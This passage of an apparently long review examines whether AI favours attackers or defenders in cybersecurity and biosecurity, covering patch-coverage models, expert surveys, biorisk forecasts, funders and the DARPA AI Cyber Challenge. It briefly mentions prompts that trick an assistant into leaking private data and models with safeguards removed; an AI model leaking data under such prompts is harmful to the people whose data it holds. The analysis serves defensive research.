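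The security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier been more pessimistic. He claimed that defensive searching barely reduces the attacker's supply of flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the best study of the question supports him, though not conclusively. His claim holds in their model when defenders have found only a small share of the flaws, but not when they have found most of them.

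### A toy model of coverage

In the zero-day model, a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and everyone who runs the software has to install it. The illustrative toy model below adds the installation step.

A program has N flaws. Each side independently finds a share x of them, so the attacker knows about N·x flaws, and the defender knows about a share x of those. Fixes reach a share p of the systems that run the program, which is their coverage. On an average system, the attacker then has

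N · x · (1 − p·x)

usable flaws. With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, 100% coverage | Usable flaws, 60% coverage | Usable flaws, 30% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 41.4 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 70 |

At full coverage, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, after which further improvement hurts the attacker. At 60% coverage, the attacker still has 40 usable flaws per system when both sides have found every flaw, about four times as many as when each had found a tenth of them. At 30% coverage, better tools always help the attacker, however many flaws the two sides have already found.

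The number of usable flaws peaks at x = 1/(2p). Since x cannot exceed 1, the number can start to fall only if p is above a half. So unless fixes reach more than half of all systems, better tools for both sides keep helping the attacker, however good the tools become. With wider coverage, improvements past the peak help the defender.

The averages also make the defender's position look better than it is. When both sides have found every flaw and coverage is 60%, an average of 40 usable flaws per system means that 60% of systems have none and 40% have all 100. A criminal who can tell the two groups apart will attack the unprotected systems, and may need only one flaw.

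Automated tools could change these numbers in either direction. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that attackers and defenders using highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would favour the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the formula would become N·x·(1 − p). Once both sides have found every flaw, that is zero at full coverage and 40 at 60% coverage. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. If attackers learn about every flaw the defender fixes, then at x = 0.5 and 60% coverage the average system has 45 usable flaws instead of 35.

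Attackers can now exploit newly disclosed software flaws quickly. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026) cites a report of a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker first ran code on a real victim's system in under four hours.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a 2022 summary of modelling at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also found that installing patches matters more than writing them. If organisations installed patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities could fall by about 25%. But if AI wrote both attacks and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on the hundredth day than without AI.

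Suppose criminals need 20 days to turn a flaw into a working attack, the developer needs 10 days to write a fix, and a hospital needs another 60 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 50 days, from day 20 to day 70. If AI lets the criminals and the developer finish immediately, the hospital is exposed for 60 days, from day 0 to day 60. If the hospital instead cut its installation time to 12 days, and the criminals and the developer still took 20 and 10 days, it would be exposed for only two days.

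### When developers keep adding flaws

Real systems change, so defenders can't work through a fixed list of flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that new features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce flaws. They add that flaws differ in value, and that some well-known attacks needed several flaws at once.

The toy model can include new flaws. Suppose developers add 10 a month, and the defender finds and fixes a share d of those outstanding at the start of the month. The number outstanding settles at 10/d, where fixes balance additions. This is 100 flaws for a defender who fixes a tenth of them each month and 20 for one who fixes half. Even a defender who fixes all of them starts each month with the 10 that developers added during the previous month. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code a month with the same number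 of flaws per page, the number outstanding doubles in each case.

Cosandal and colleagues model attack and defence as a race between a defender who fixes flaws and attackers who exploit them. Flaws appear at random. The defender takes a random time to discover each one, then fixes the discovered flaws one at a time in the order of discovery. Meanwhile, some attackers find a flaw independently, and each attacker working on it attracts others. An attacker leaves after exploiting the flaw once.

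The outcome depends on three rates:

- *Attacker growth* is the rate at which each attacker attracts others, minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave.
- *The discovery rate* is how fast the defender finds a flaw.
- *The effective patching rate* is how fast the defender can fix flaws, minus how fast new ones appear. A defender who barely keeps up with new flaws has a long queue.

Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the growth rate of attackers is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. In their model, the number of attackers on an open flaw grows exponentially, while the chance that the flaw is still open falls exponentially. If the number of attackers grows too fast, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time are exploited so often that the average becomes infinite. Even then, most flaws may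 be exploited only a few times, and in reality the supply of attackers is limited.

They give an example in which AI doubles the capabilities of both sides:

| | Without AI | With doubled capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unlimited |

The defender fixes twice as many flaws while the number of new ones stays the same, so the net rate of patching rises sixfold. This doesn't help, because attackers now multiply faster than the defender can discover flaws.

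However, Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so net growth nearly quadruples. If attackers also finish twice as fast, the same formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than without AI. If developers then also write flaws twice as fast, the figure returns to 34, because every process has sped up equally. The example shows that equal progress can hurt defenders, but whether it does depends on which steps AI speeds up.

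Whether the average number of exploits is unlimited also depends on how attackers behave. Cosandal and colleagues analyse a second version of the model, in which attackers attract fewer newcomers over time and the average always stays finite. Their simulations match their formulas in both versions, but this only confirms the algebra. Choosing between the versions would require data on real attackers.

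In both cases, if discovery and patching draw on the same fixed capacity, a defender does best by making the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. With a total capacity of 0.7 and new flaws appearing at a rate of 0.3, this means 0.5 for patching and 0.2 for discovery. A tool that speeds up the faster step may therefore do little good, and finding out which step is slower requires field data on discovery and repair. The model also assumes that a flaw is gone everywhere once the defender has patched it, so outcomes would be worse than these results suggest if patches reached few systems.

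### One fix for a whole class of flaws

If a single change removes many flaws, a defender can do better than repairing them one by one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) quantifies this advantage. It studies attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick an assistant into leaking private data, but the mathematics applies to any finite list of weaknesses that meets the model's conditions.

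One model divides the possible attacks into regions, each containing the attacks that one repair would stop. Defenders test in rounds. As long as a region still contains an attack, they have a probability of at least η of finding one there in each round. When they find one, they repair the whole region, and later updates never undo the repair. The expected number of rounds until every region is safe is then at most the sum of 1/η over all the regions.

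For example, if three regions have η of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05, the limit is 2 + 4 + 20 = 26 rounds. The third region, which testers rarely reach, accounts for 20 of these. If repairs there work only half the time, that number rises to 40. Better testing of the third region would save far more time than better testing of the other two.

Majumdar and Chavan also compare repairs that stop a single attack with repairs that stop a whole region of attacks. Suppose there are 100 attacks, and each round tests one at random. If each repair stops only the attack just tested, their formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to stop all 100, because towards the end nearly every test hits an attack that has already been stopped. If the attacks fall into ten regions of ten, and each repair covers a region, the average is about 29 rounds. Even if a regional repair costs ten times as much as a single one,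 the total repair cost is the same and the work takes about an eighteenth as many rounds.

A fix for a class of flaws also covers those that nobody has found yet. If developers rewrite a program in a language that prevents most memory errors, they remove the existing errors, including unknown ones, and prevent most new ones. In the toy model, this lowers both N and the number of new flaws each month, while repairing a single memory error lowers neither.

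Both conditions on repairs can fail. Majumdar and Chavan cite work showing that further training can disrupt an AI model's safeguards, so defenders have to retest old repairs after every update. And if new kinds of attack keep appearing, the defender may eventually stop each one but never have all of them covered at the same time.

The second half of their paper is the game in the title. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the choice before responding. Here the defender pays for two things, a rate of discovering flaws before a break-in and a rate of repairing the damage after one. The attacker then decides how hard to search. He gives up entirely once

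discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access per unit of time × attacker's productivity ÷ cost of his effort.

Faster repair helps deter the attacker because it leaves him less time to profit from a break-in. In the paper's illustrative units, both of the defender's rates start at 1 and the right-hand side is 4, which gives a break-in probability of 50%. If AI cuts the cost of the attacker's effort to a quarter, the right-hand side rises to 16 and the probability to 75%. The defender would then have to make both discovery and repair four times as fast to deter him, instead of twice as fast.

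Deterrence may cost more than the losses it prevents, in which case the defender does better to accept some break-ins and keep them short. The game has only one target, but a real attacker who gives up on one may look for another, much as card fraudsters moved to other kinds of payment.

### Organisations that lag behind

Cheaper attacks matter most to organisations that attackers used to ignore. Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly. The UK government found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the previous year.

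Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often a reasonable bet because most stages of an attack needed skilled people, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered them. Software jobs drew some of these people away from crime, and the risk of arrest discouraged others. CNAS (2025), a report from an American defence think tank, likewise treats attackers' time as a bottleneck that sufficiently capable AI could remove.

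Suppose breaking into a small dental practice's computers takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average. The criminal leaves the practice alone, and its owner saves money by not paying for security. If AI cuts the criminal's costs to $200, the practice becomes worth attacking even though nothing about it has changed. Patients are also harmed if their records leak, but the practice rarely has to compensate them, so the owner has less reason to prevent leaks.

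Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so a lagging company that catches up with today's best defenders may still be too slow. They think many companies will start to invest only after suffering substantial damage. The PaperCut campaign is a single case, but it fits their prediction of cheap attacks on many targets, since it compromised at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries.

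The survey figures are weak evidence of coverage, because firms may ignore their written policies, and a small firm that has no policy may use software that updates itself. But if only 32% of firms installed a fix within two weeks, coverage during those weeks would be well below a half. In the toy model, better tools on both sides would then keep helping attackers.

Patches that don't require a decision from the organisations they protect have an advantage. A dental practice that keeps its records with a well-defended online service benefits from the service's security team without hiring anyone. Murphy and Stone agree that some of the spending by firms such as Apple and Google protects their customers in this way, but add that many customers run enough software of their own to need their own defences.

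### What AI gives each side

Most of these models isolate a few causes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) instead collects nine arguments from the literature for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, along with 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict. Lohn considers how AI at different levels of ability would change each one and lists 44 expected effects. He concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer about whether attackers or defenders gain.

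The arguments that attackers need only one success and that they have to get through every defence seem to contradict each other, but both can be true of the same attack. One stolen password gets a criminal into an arms manufacturer's network, but he still can't open the most sensitive files without a second employee's approval. By adding layers like this, defenders make a single success less useful to an attacker. They can also design the systems that attackers have to enter and watch their own networks, while attackers choose whom to attack and when.

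Lohn also lists reliability and bureaucracy among the burdens on defenders. A hospital can't install a fix that might stop its ventilators, whereas a criminal whose AI agent fails nine times out of ten can often run it again. Unreliable AI is therefore more useful to attackers than to defenders, and this advantage should shrink as AI becomes more reliable. More reliable AI won't reduce bureaucracy in the same way, because a committee that meets once a month takes just as long to approve a fix, however quickly AI writes it.

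Murphy and Stone summarise Lohn as expecting AI to lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend" and possibly to faster discovery of flaws. He also thinks AI may help developers design software with fewer flaws. In the toy model, these three effects would respectively raise the number of new flaws, raise x for both sides, and lower the number of mistakes per program. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and doesn't estimate the size of each effect, so they don't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall.

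Scholars lean towards the view that attackers have the advantage today, but they don't all agree, and published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million. A defender choosing a project benefits more from knowing which way a tool would shift the balance between attack and defence than from knowing where that balance is now.

### Biology and public information

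Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce their pattern:

- If the defender fully protects a point, attacks there fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, at least one point is likely to have a gap.
- An attack that gets through anywhere does real harm, and one that gets through nowhere does almost none.

They leave pathogens and phishing for future work, so applying the conditions to biology or public information is only an analogy.

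The conditions fit the screening of DNA orders quite well, at least for known threats. A defender can list the points to protect, which are the companies that make DNA. A company that recognises a dangerous sequence can refuse the order. But a buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen, so a scheme that covers 90% of companies may barely slow a determined buyer. The list of dangerous sequences is harder to complete, because an attacker could alter a known sequence or design a new one.

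The analogy with software fails once a pathogen is spreading. Defenders can't make people immune to infection in general, and a vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives. Filtering indoor air is more like fixing a whole class of software flaws, because a filter can remove airborne particles regardless of which pathogen they carry.

Partial coverage also helps more against an infection than against a hacker. If people mix at random and each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a vaccine that fully blocks transmission stops the outbreak from growing once two thirds of people are vaccinated. The remaining third are then much safer too. An attacker who is looking for unpatched computers can still find them, so patching other computers doesn't protect them in this way.

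Public information fits the conditions worst. Nobody can list the flaws that make a voter open to persuasion, and nobody would want to remove them all, because the same openness lets her learn from a good argument. Even a prompt correction may not cancel the effect of a false story, so a defender can't fully protect any point.

Missile defence, which Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast with software flaws, is a closer comparison. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If 100 missiles each face one interceptor that works 90% of the time, 10 get through on average. With 1,000 of each, 100 get through. More investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker and never starts to favour the defender. Similarly, a platform that catches 90% of fabricated posts lets through ten times as many when the total rises tenfold, even if it checks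 them all. The harm probably grows more slowly than the number of posts, because people read only so much.

Phishing lies somewhere between software attacks and persuasion. Training can't make every employee immune to a well-written message, and new employees keep arriving. But a company can issue physical security keys that won't log in to a fake website, so phishing messages that rely on fake login pages fail even when an employee believes them.

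## What experts and funders judge to be fixable

Models of attack and defence depend on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of an engineered epidemic. Researchers often ask experts to estimate these numbers. Funders make similar judgments when they choose what to pay for.

### A survey of research priorities

For *Expert Survey* (2025), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research into AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one area. Respondents picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated about five areas each.

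For each area, they said how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million extra over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Some of the results were:

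| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Threat detection and incident response | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 |
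| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Six of the top ten areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests can warn people about a danger but don't reduce it. The wording of the tractability statement may have favoured these areas, because research on measurement is especially likely to produce measurable advances.

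Security engineering scored lower. Respondents thought access control very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for areas like this, so a low score here doesn't mean the problem can't be fixed.

The survey provides little direct evidence about technical patches, because O'Brien and colleagues included only work on AI models and their immediate surroundings. Access control in the survey means protecting an AI system, not a hospital's patient records. Auditing mechanisms and methods for detecting AI-generated output, two of the areas closest to patches, received too few ratings to appear in the ranking.

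Even for the areas it covers, the survey doesn't measure tractability as the amount of harm extra work would remove. The importance statement assumes that people will implement the solution, so it leaves out coverage. The tractability statement is about research progress, and a team can make a lot of progress on a filter that no company installs. The survey also records how strongly people agree rather than how large an effect they expect, so two people might both tick "strongly agree" when one is sure that a fix would cut the risk by a fifth and the other is sure it would cut it by nine tenths.

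The samples are also tiny. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 1, its average importance rating would have fallen to 4 and its promise score to 17, moving it from first place to a tie for fourteenth. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as "directional".

People may also rate their own field too highly. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written the key papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. Almost every respondent (52 of 53) found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal for funders, but researchers who believe in their own work would be expected to answer the same way. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own work. The three people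 who rated "double descent", a topic in the theory of machine learning, gave its importance an average of only 2, which is some evidence against a uniform bias. A future survey could also ask each expert to rate a neighbouring field, so that outsiders' scores can be compared with insiders'.

Self-selection is a separate problem, because nine in ten of the invited researchers didn't take part, and those who did may have been unusually worried about AI or unusually hopeful about reducing its risks. Most participants were computer scientists, who know whether a tool can be built but may know less about whether a water company would use it.

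*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers society's defences. Its goals include building AI systems that specialise in defence, teaching people to recognise manipulation and helping institutions recover from disruption. It also calls for work on AI-enabled terrorism and cyberattacks within months. That timeline shows that the problems are considered urgent, but not that they are tractable, and the document acknowledges that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents.

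### How much would safeguards reduce biological risk?

Asking for probabilities gives more useful answers than asking for agreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000, and how that chance would change under various conditions. The median expert gave these answers:

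| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk in this scenario, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about 89% of the added risk. If these figures are right, the exposure is highly fixable.

However, the 0.4% is for a package of safeguards. AI companies would have to keep the parameters of their most capable models private and protect the models against jailbreaking. Major economies would also have to require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. Only the screening is a technical patch, and it relies on a law to get companies to use it. Because the 0.4% covers the whole package, it doesn't show how much screening alone would achieve. Screening might account for most of the effect, or for very little if the restrictions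 on models had already stopped nearly everyone.

The experts also had to imagine attacks that have never happened. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where experts can consult decades of breach reports and public catalogues of software flaws (CVEs). Sophisticated modern biological attacks are too rare to have left a comparable record. The paper therefore recommends panels that combine biosecurity researchers with people who understand weapons programmes and people who know how well biological defences work.

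#### How accurate were the experts?

Some of the forecasts can be checked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to existing models and found that AI had already matched such a team.

A later forecast was wrong in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their safeguards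 removed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual success rate | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest. The virologists knew most about the work but did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. However, the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. Superforecasters did better mainly at guessing how many novices would succeed. On the benefit from AI, their two medians differed by 8 percentage points and the virologists' by 10, while the trial found no benefit.

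About five people in one group and four in the other succeeded in the trial, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, and newer models may help more. Still, the same kinds of experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. This makes it hard to trust their estimates of how much risk AI adds, which the estimated benefit of the safeguards depends on.

The respondents also disagreed widely about the size of the danger. Before they knew the trial's results, a quarter of them put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. A patch that halved the risk of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people would save an average of 2.5 lives a year at the lower estimate and 500 at the higher one, so two funders who agree on how much the patch reduces the risk could still disagree about whether to pay for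 it.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the respondents again, the range of forecasts had narrowed and the median had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents may have learned from the trial, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, and people sometimes move towards a group's view without better reason to believe it.

A workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) supports a weaker but safer conclusion. Participants were unsure how quickly AI would increase biological risk, but many were confident that people could reduce the risk meaningfully today. These views are compatible, because one can judge that a defence helps without knowing the size of the threat. Participants favoured several layers of defence, including safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders. The report doesn't show how much each layer helps.

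Some researchers hope to replace part of an expert panel with AI models that simulate experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions encouraging results, including simulated estimates that correlate closely with those of real experts. It recommends using the simulated experts in a structured process such as a Delphi study, where panellists give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But agreement with human experts is reassuring only if the humans are right, and the report notes that groups of human experts disagree with each other. In the Active Site trial, the virologists were wrong by 35 percentage points about the novices with AI, and a model that imitated them perfectly would have made the same error.

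### Capacity and tractability

A different approach is to measure how well prepared a society is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is the ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock, which might depend on emergency services or stockpiles of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term steps, such as training more security staff or screening DNA orders.

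None of these can be observed directly, so an assessor chooses indicators. He first works out how an attack would cause harm and which capacities would limit it, then looks for data that roughly track those capacities. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires or expert ratings. For coping with cyberattacks, Gandhi and colleagues suggest the rate at which organisations install security updates, which is a direct measure of coverage. They also suggest counting a country's users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a stand-in for its supply of security professionals. That indicator is less convincing, because many programmers know little about security. (One of the paper's four authors worked on it while at GitHub.)

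Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia and found several possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government. They couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough". They also found a health security index with detailed, usable data, but no equivalent for cybersecurity. They gave Australia no overall score and described the choice of indicators as provisional.

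Even a perfectly accurate capacity score measures only how well a society can cope now, whereas tractability is how much further work would help. Suppose two countries have the same score on one indicator, with 40% of hospitals in each installing security updates within two weeks. The problem is much more tractable in the first country, where most of the other hospitals have modern computers with automatic updates switched off, so a software supplier could raise coverage quickly by changing the default setting. In the second, the other hospitals rely on old medical scanners whose makers no longer issue updates, and they would have to replace the scanners.

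A funder can also improve an indicator without reducing the exposure it is meant to measure. For example, a government could raise its country's number of GitHub users by signing up every schoolchild without making its hospitals any safer.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else. A company increases society's vulnerability when its agents spread widely or become part of critical infrastructure, because more people then suffer if the agents fail. It can add to coping capacity by giving customers monitoring tools that show when an agent has gone wrong. It can build adaptive capacity by testing its products for weaknesses, publishing what it learns from failures and restricting the use of agents in critical settings.

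Simons and colleagues apply their indicators to Microsoft's public documents. These are good evidence of which features and rules Microsoft says it offers, but much weaker evidence of what happens in practice, since a customer may never switch on a monitoring tool or read its alerts. Checking that would require data from customers.

### What funders pay for

Money is a better guide to a funder's beliefs than a list of priorities, because a dollar spent on one project can't go to another. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI, has a large programme on what it calls AI resilience. According to Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, it was finalising more than $130 million in grants within a few months of starting. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, lists four areas:

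- *Biological resilience*, with priority for defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air.
- *Cyber resilience*, mainly for important organisations that can't afford the defences large companies buy.
- *The safety of AI models*, including independent testing.
- *The effects of AI on young people*, starting with research.

Zaremba says the areas were chosen because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". These criteria resemble importance and tractability, but he doesn't estimate either or say how the money is divided between the areas.

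Only the first two areas, biology and cybersecurity, consist mainly of technical patches. Work on the models themselves falls outside the definition, and the programme on young people is meant to find out what the problem is. The list therefore suggests that the foundation sees biology and cybersecurity as the best places for outside defences. Its choices within those areas fit the models of attack and defence. Cleaner air works like a fix for a whole class of flaws, and help for poorer organisations raises coverage where it is lowest. Persuasion and fabricated media don't have their own areas, but this doesn't show that the foundation thinks them hopeless, since it plans to expand and may have left them out for other reasons.

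The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has spread its funding more widely. In October 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it opened a £4 million round of grants for protecting the systems that society depends on. Applicants could ask for up to £200,000 to study risks such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and failures of AI in finance or healthcare. That is enough for a research project but not for installing a tool in every hospital. A funder may offer grants of this kind because it doesn't yet know whether an exposure is fixable and wants to find out.

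Both programmes' choices show that the funders expected the projects to do some good, but they aren't evidence that the projects work. That would require measuring the harm, or something closely related to it, with and without each project. Zaremba supports his case by pointing out that building codes and fire brigades made fire safer, and that circuit breakers and independent testing made electricity safer. But he says that fire safety took millennia to develop and electrical safety took decades, while AI resilience has to develop in years. According to Simons and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats building societal resilience as an important area for further investigation.

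The OpenAI Foundation also has a conflict of interest. It holds a large stake in OpenAI, which benefits if the public and regulators believe that society can cope with more capable models. Simons and colleagues warn that technology companies use the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. They also mention the objection that talk of resilience makes AI seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. A water company might reasonably ask why it should pay for protection against a danger that an AI company helped to create. The foundation does plan to pay for some of that protection, and it also funds work on model safety. The source of funding doesn't change how well an air filter works. The conflict matters more when the foundation describes the size of a risk or the success of a project, so outsiders should do the evaluation.

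Research from AI companies calls for similar caution. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't discover everything a model will be able to do by testing it before release, because users can give it tools, combine it with private data or let it spend more computing power on each answer. In one case, a small open-weight model used extra computing power to match larger reasoning models. They therefore want societal resilience to complement controls on models, companies and AI agents. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share the burden of safety with others under this approach. That interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and they say that controls on models should remain.

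### What counts as defensive

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a general case for funding defences in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and should prefer those that don't require handing power to a central authority. He called this position "d/acc", short for "acceleration" with a "d" that can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, among other things.

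Buterin sorts defensive technologies by what they protect. In the physical world, he separates large-scale defences, such as infrastructure that keeps working during a war or disaster, from microscopic ones, such as air filtering and vaccines. In the digital world, he separates cyber defence from information defence. Reasonable people can usually agree on who the attacker is when someone breaks into a computer, but often not when someone spreads a political claim. Buterin therefore favours tools that help people judge such claims for themselves, such as notes that social network users add to misleading posts.

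This last distinction matches the testability rule for technological fixes, on which persuasion scored badly. Buterin also has an interest here, because his examples of digital defence include blockchains and related cryptography, which he works on.

Defensive acceleration is difficult mainly because "defensive" is hard to define. The same program can find a software flaw for the company that will fix it or for a criminal who will exploit it. Encryption protects the messages of both dissidents and fraudsters. A country with a perfect missile shield can attack its neighbours without fearing retaliation. Some experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues had similar worries. One thought that research on forecasting AI's abilities might help developers build more dangerous models. Others thought that tools for monitoring AI agents overlapped with surveillance and should stay out of governments'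 direct control.

A funder can avoid some of this by judging the project instead of the type of technology. Suppose one team publishes a flaw-finding tool for anyone to download, and another gives the same tool to the maintainers of widely used software three months before releasing it. The second team gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the tool. Whether three months is enough depends on how quickly maintainers can write fixes and users install them.

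## Controlled tests of software repair and DNA-order screening

Experts' ratings and funders' choices are predictions that a patch will work. A controlled test tries the patch on cases where the tester already knows the right answer. For example, a tester could run a phishing filter on a thousand emails, including two hundred known to be phishing, and measure how many of the two hundred it stops, how many genuine emails it blocks by mistake, and what it costs to run.

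The test can't show how many companies will use the filter, because the tester installed it herself. It also leaves out most of how criminals would respond, since her two hundred emails stay the same however good the filter gets. Failing such a test is therefore more conclusive than passing it. A filter that misses known phishing emails is unlikely to do better against criminals who are trying to evade it.

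### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. Its system then ran for about 143 hours, during which the team couldn't intervene.

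The organisers needed flaws whose location they knew but that no AI model could have read about in training. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the contest by a group that includes competitors and organisers, reports that experts planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, such as the file-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws in real software. Of the 48 scored tasks, 16 gave the systems a whole program to search and 32 gave them a batch of recent changes. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

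To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A repair had to stop the attacks any team had found for that flaw and leave the program's normal functions intact. Automated tests can miss damage to those functions, so the organisers also checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on AI repair agents.

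DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68% of all planted flaws, or 80% of those found). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and repaired 25%, though on different flaws and under tighter restrictions. The totals for the final count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a company that installed just one of them should expect lower rates.

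The official cost of about $152 is per task, not per repair. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, results slides published by the team that came second, defines a task as any success, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 repaired flaws. This probably overstates the cost of a single repair, because the teams duplicated each other's work and the money also paid for finding flaws. Neither figure includes the two years engineers spent building the systems.

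The planted flaws were in real software, so the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. By the later count, the systems repaired 48% of the real flaws they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. The sample of 25 is small, but real flaws are a better guide to ordinary software, and these suggest that the planted ones were easier to repair. The teams kept searching after the final and had found 83 flaws in important open-source software by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

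#### How much of this was new?

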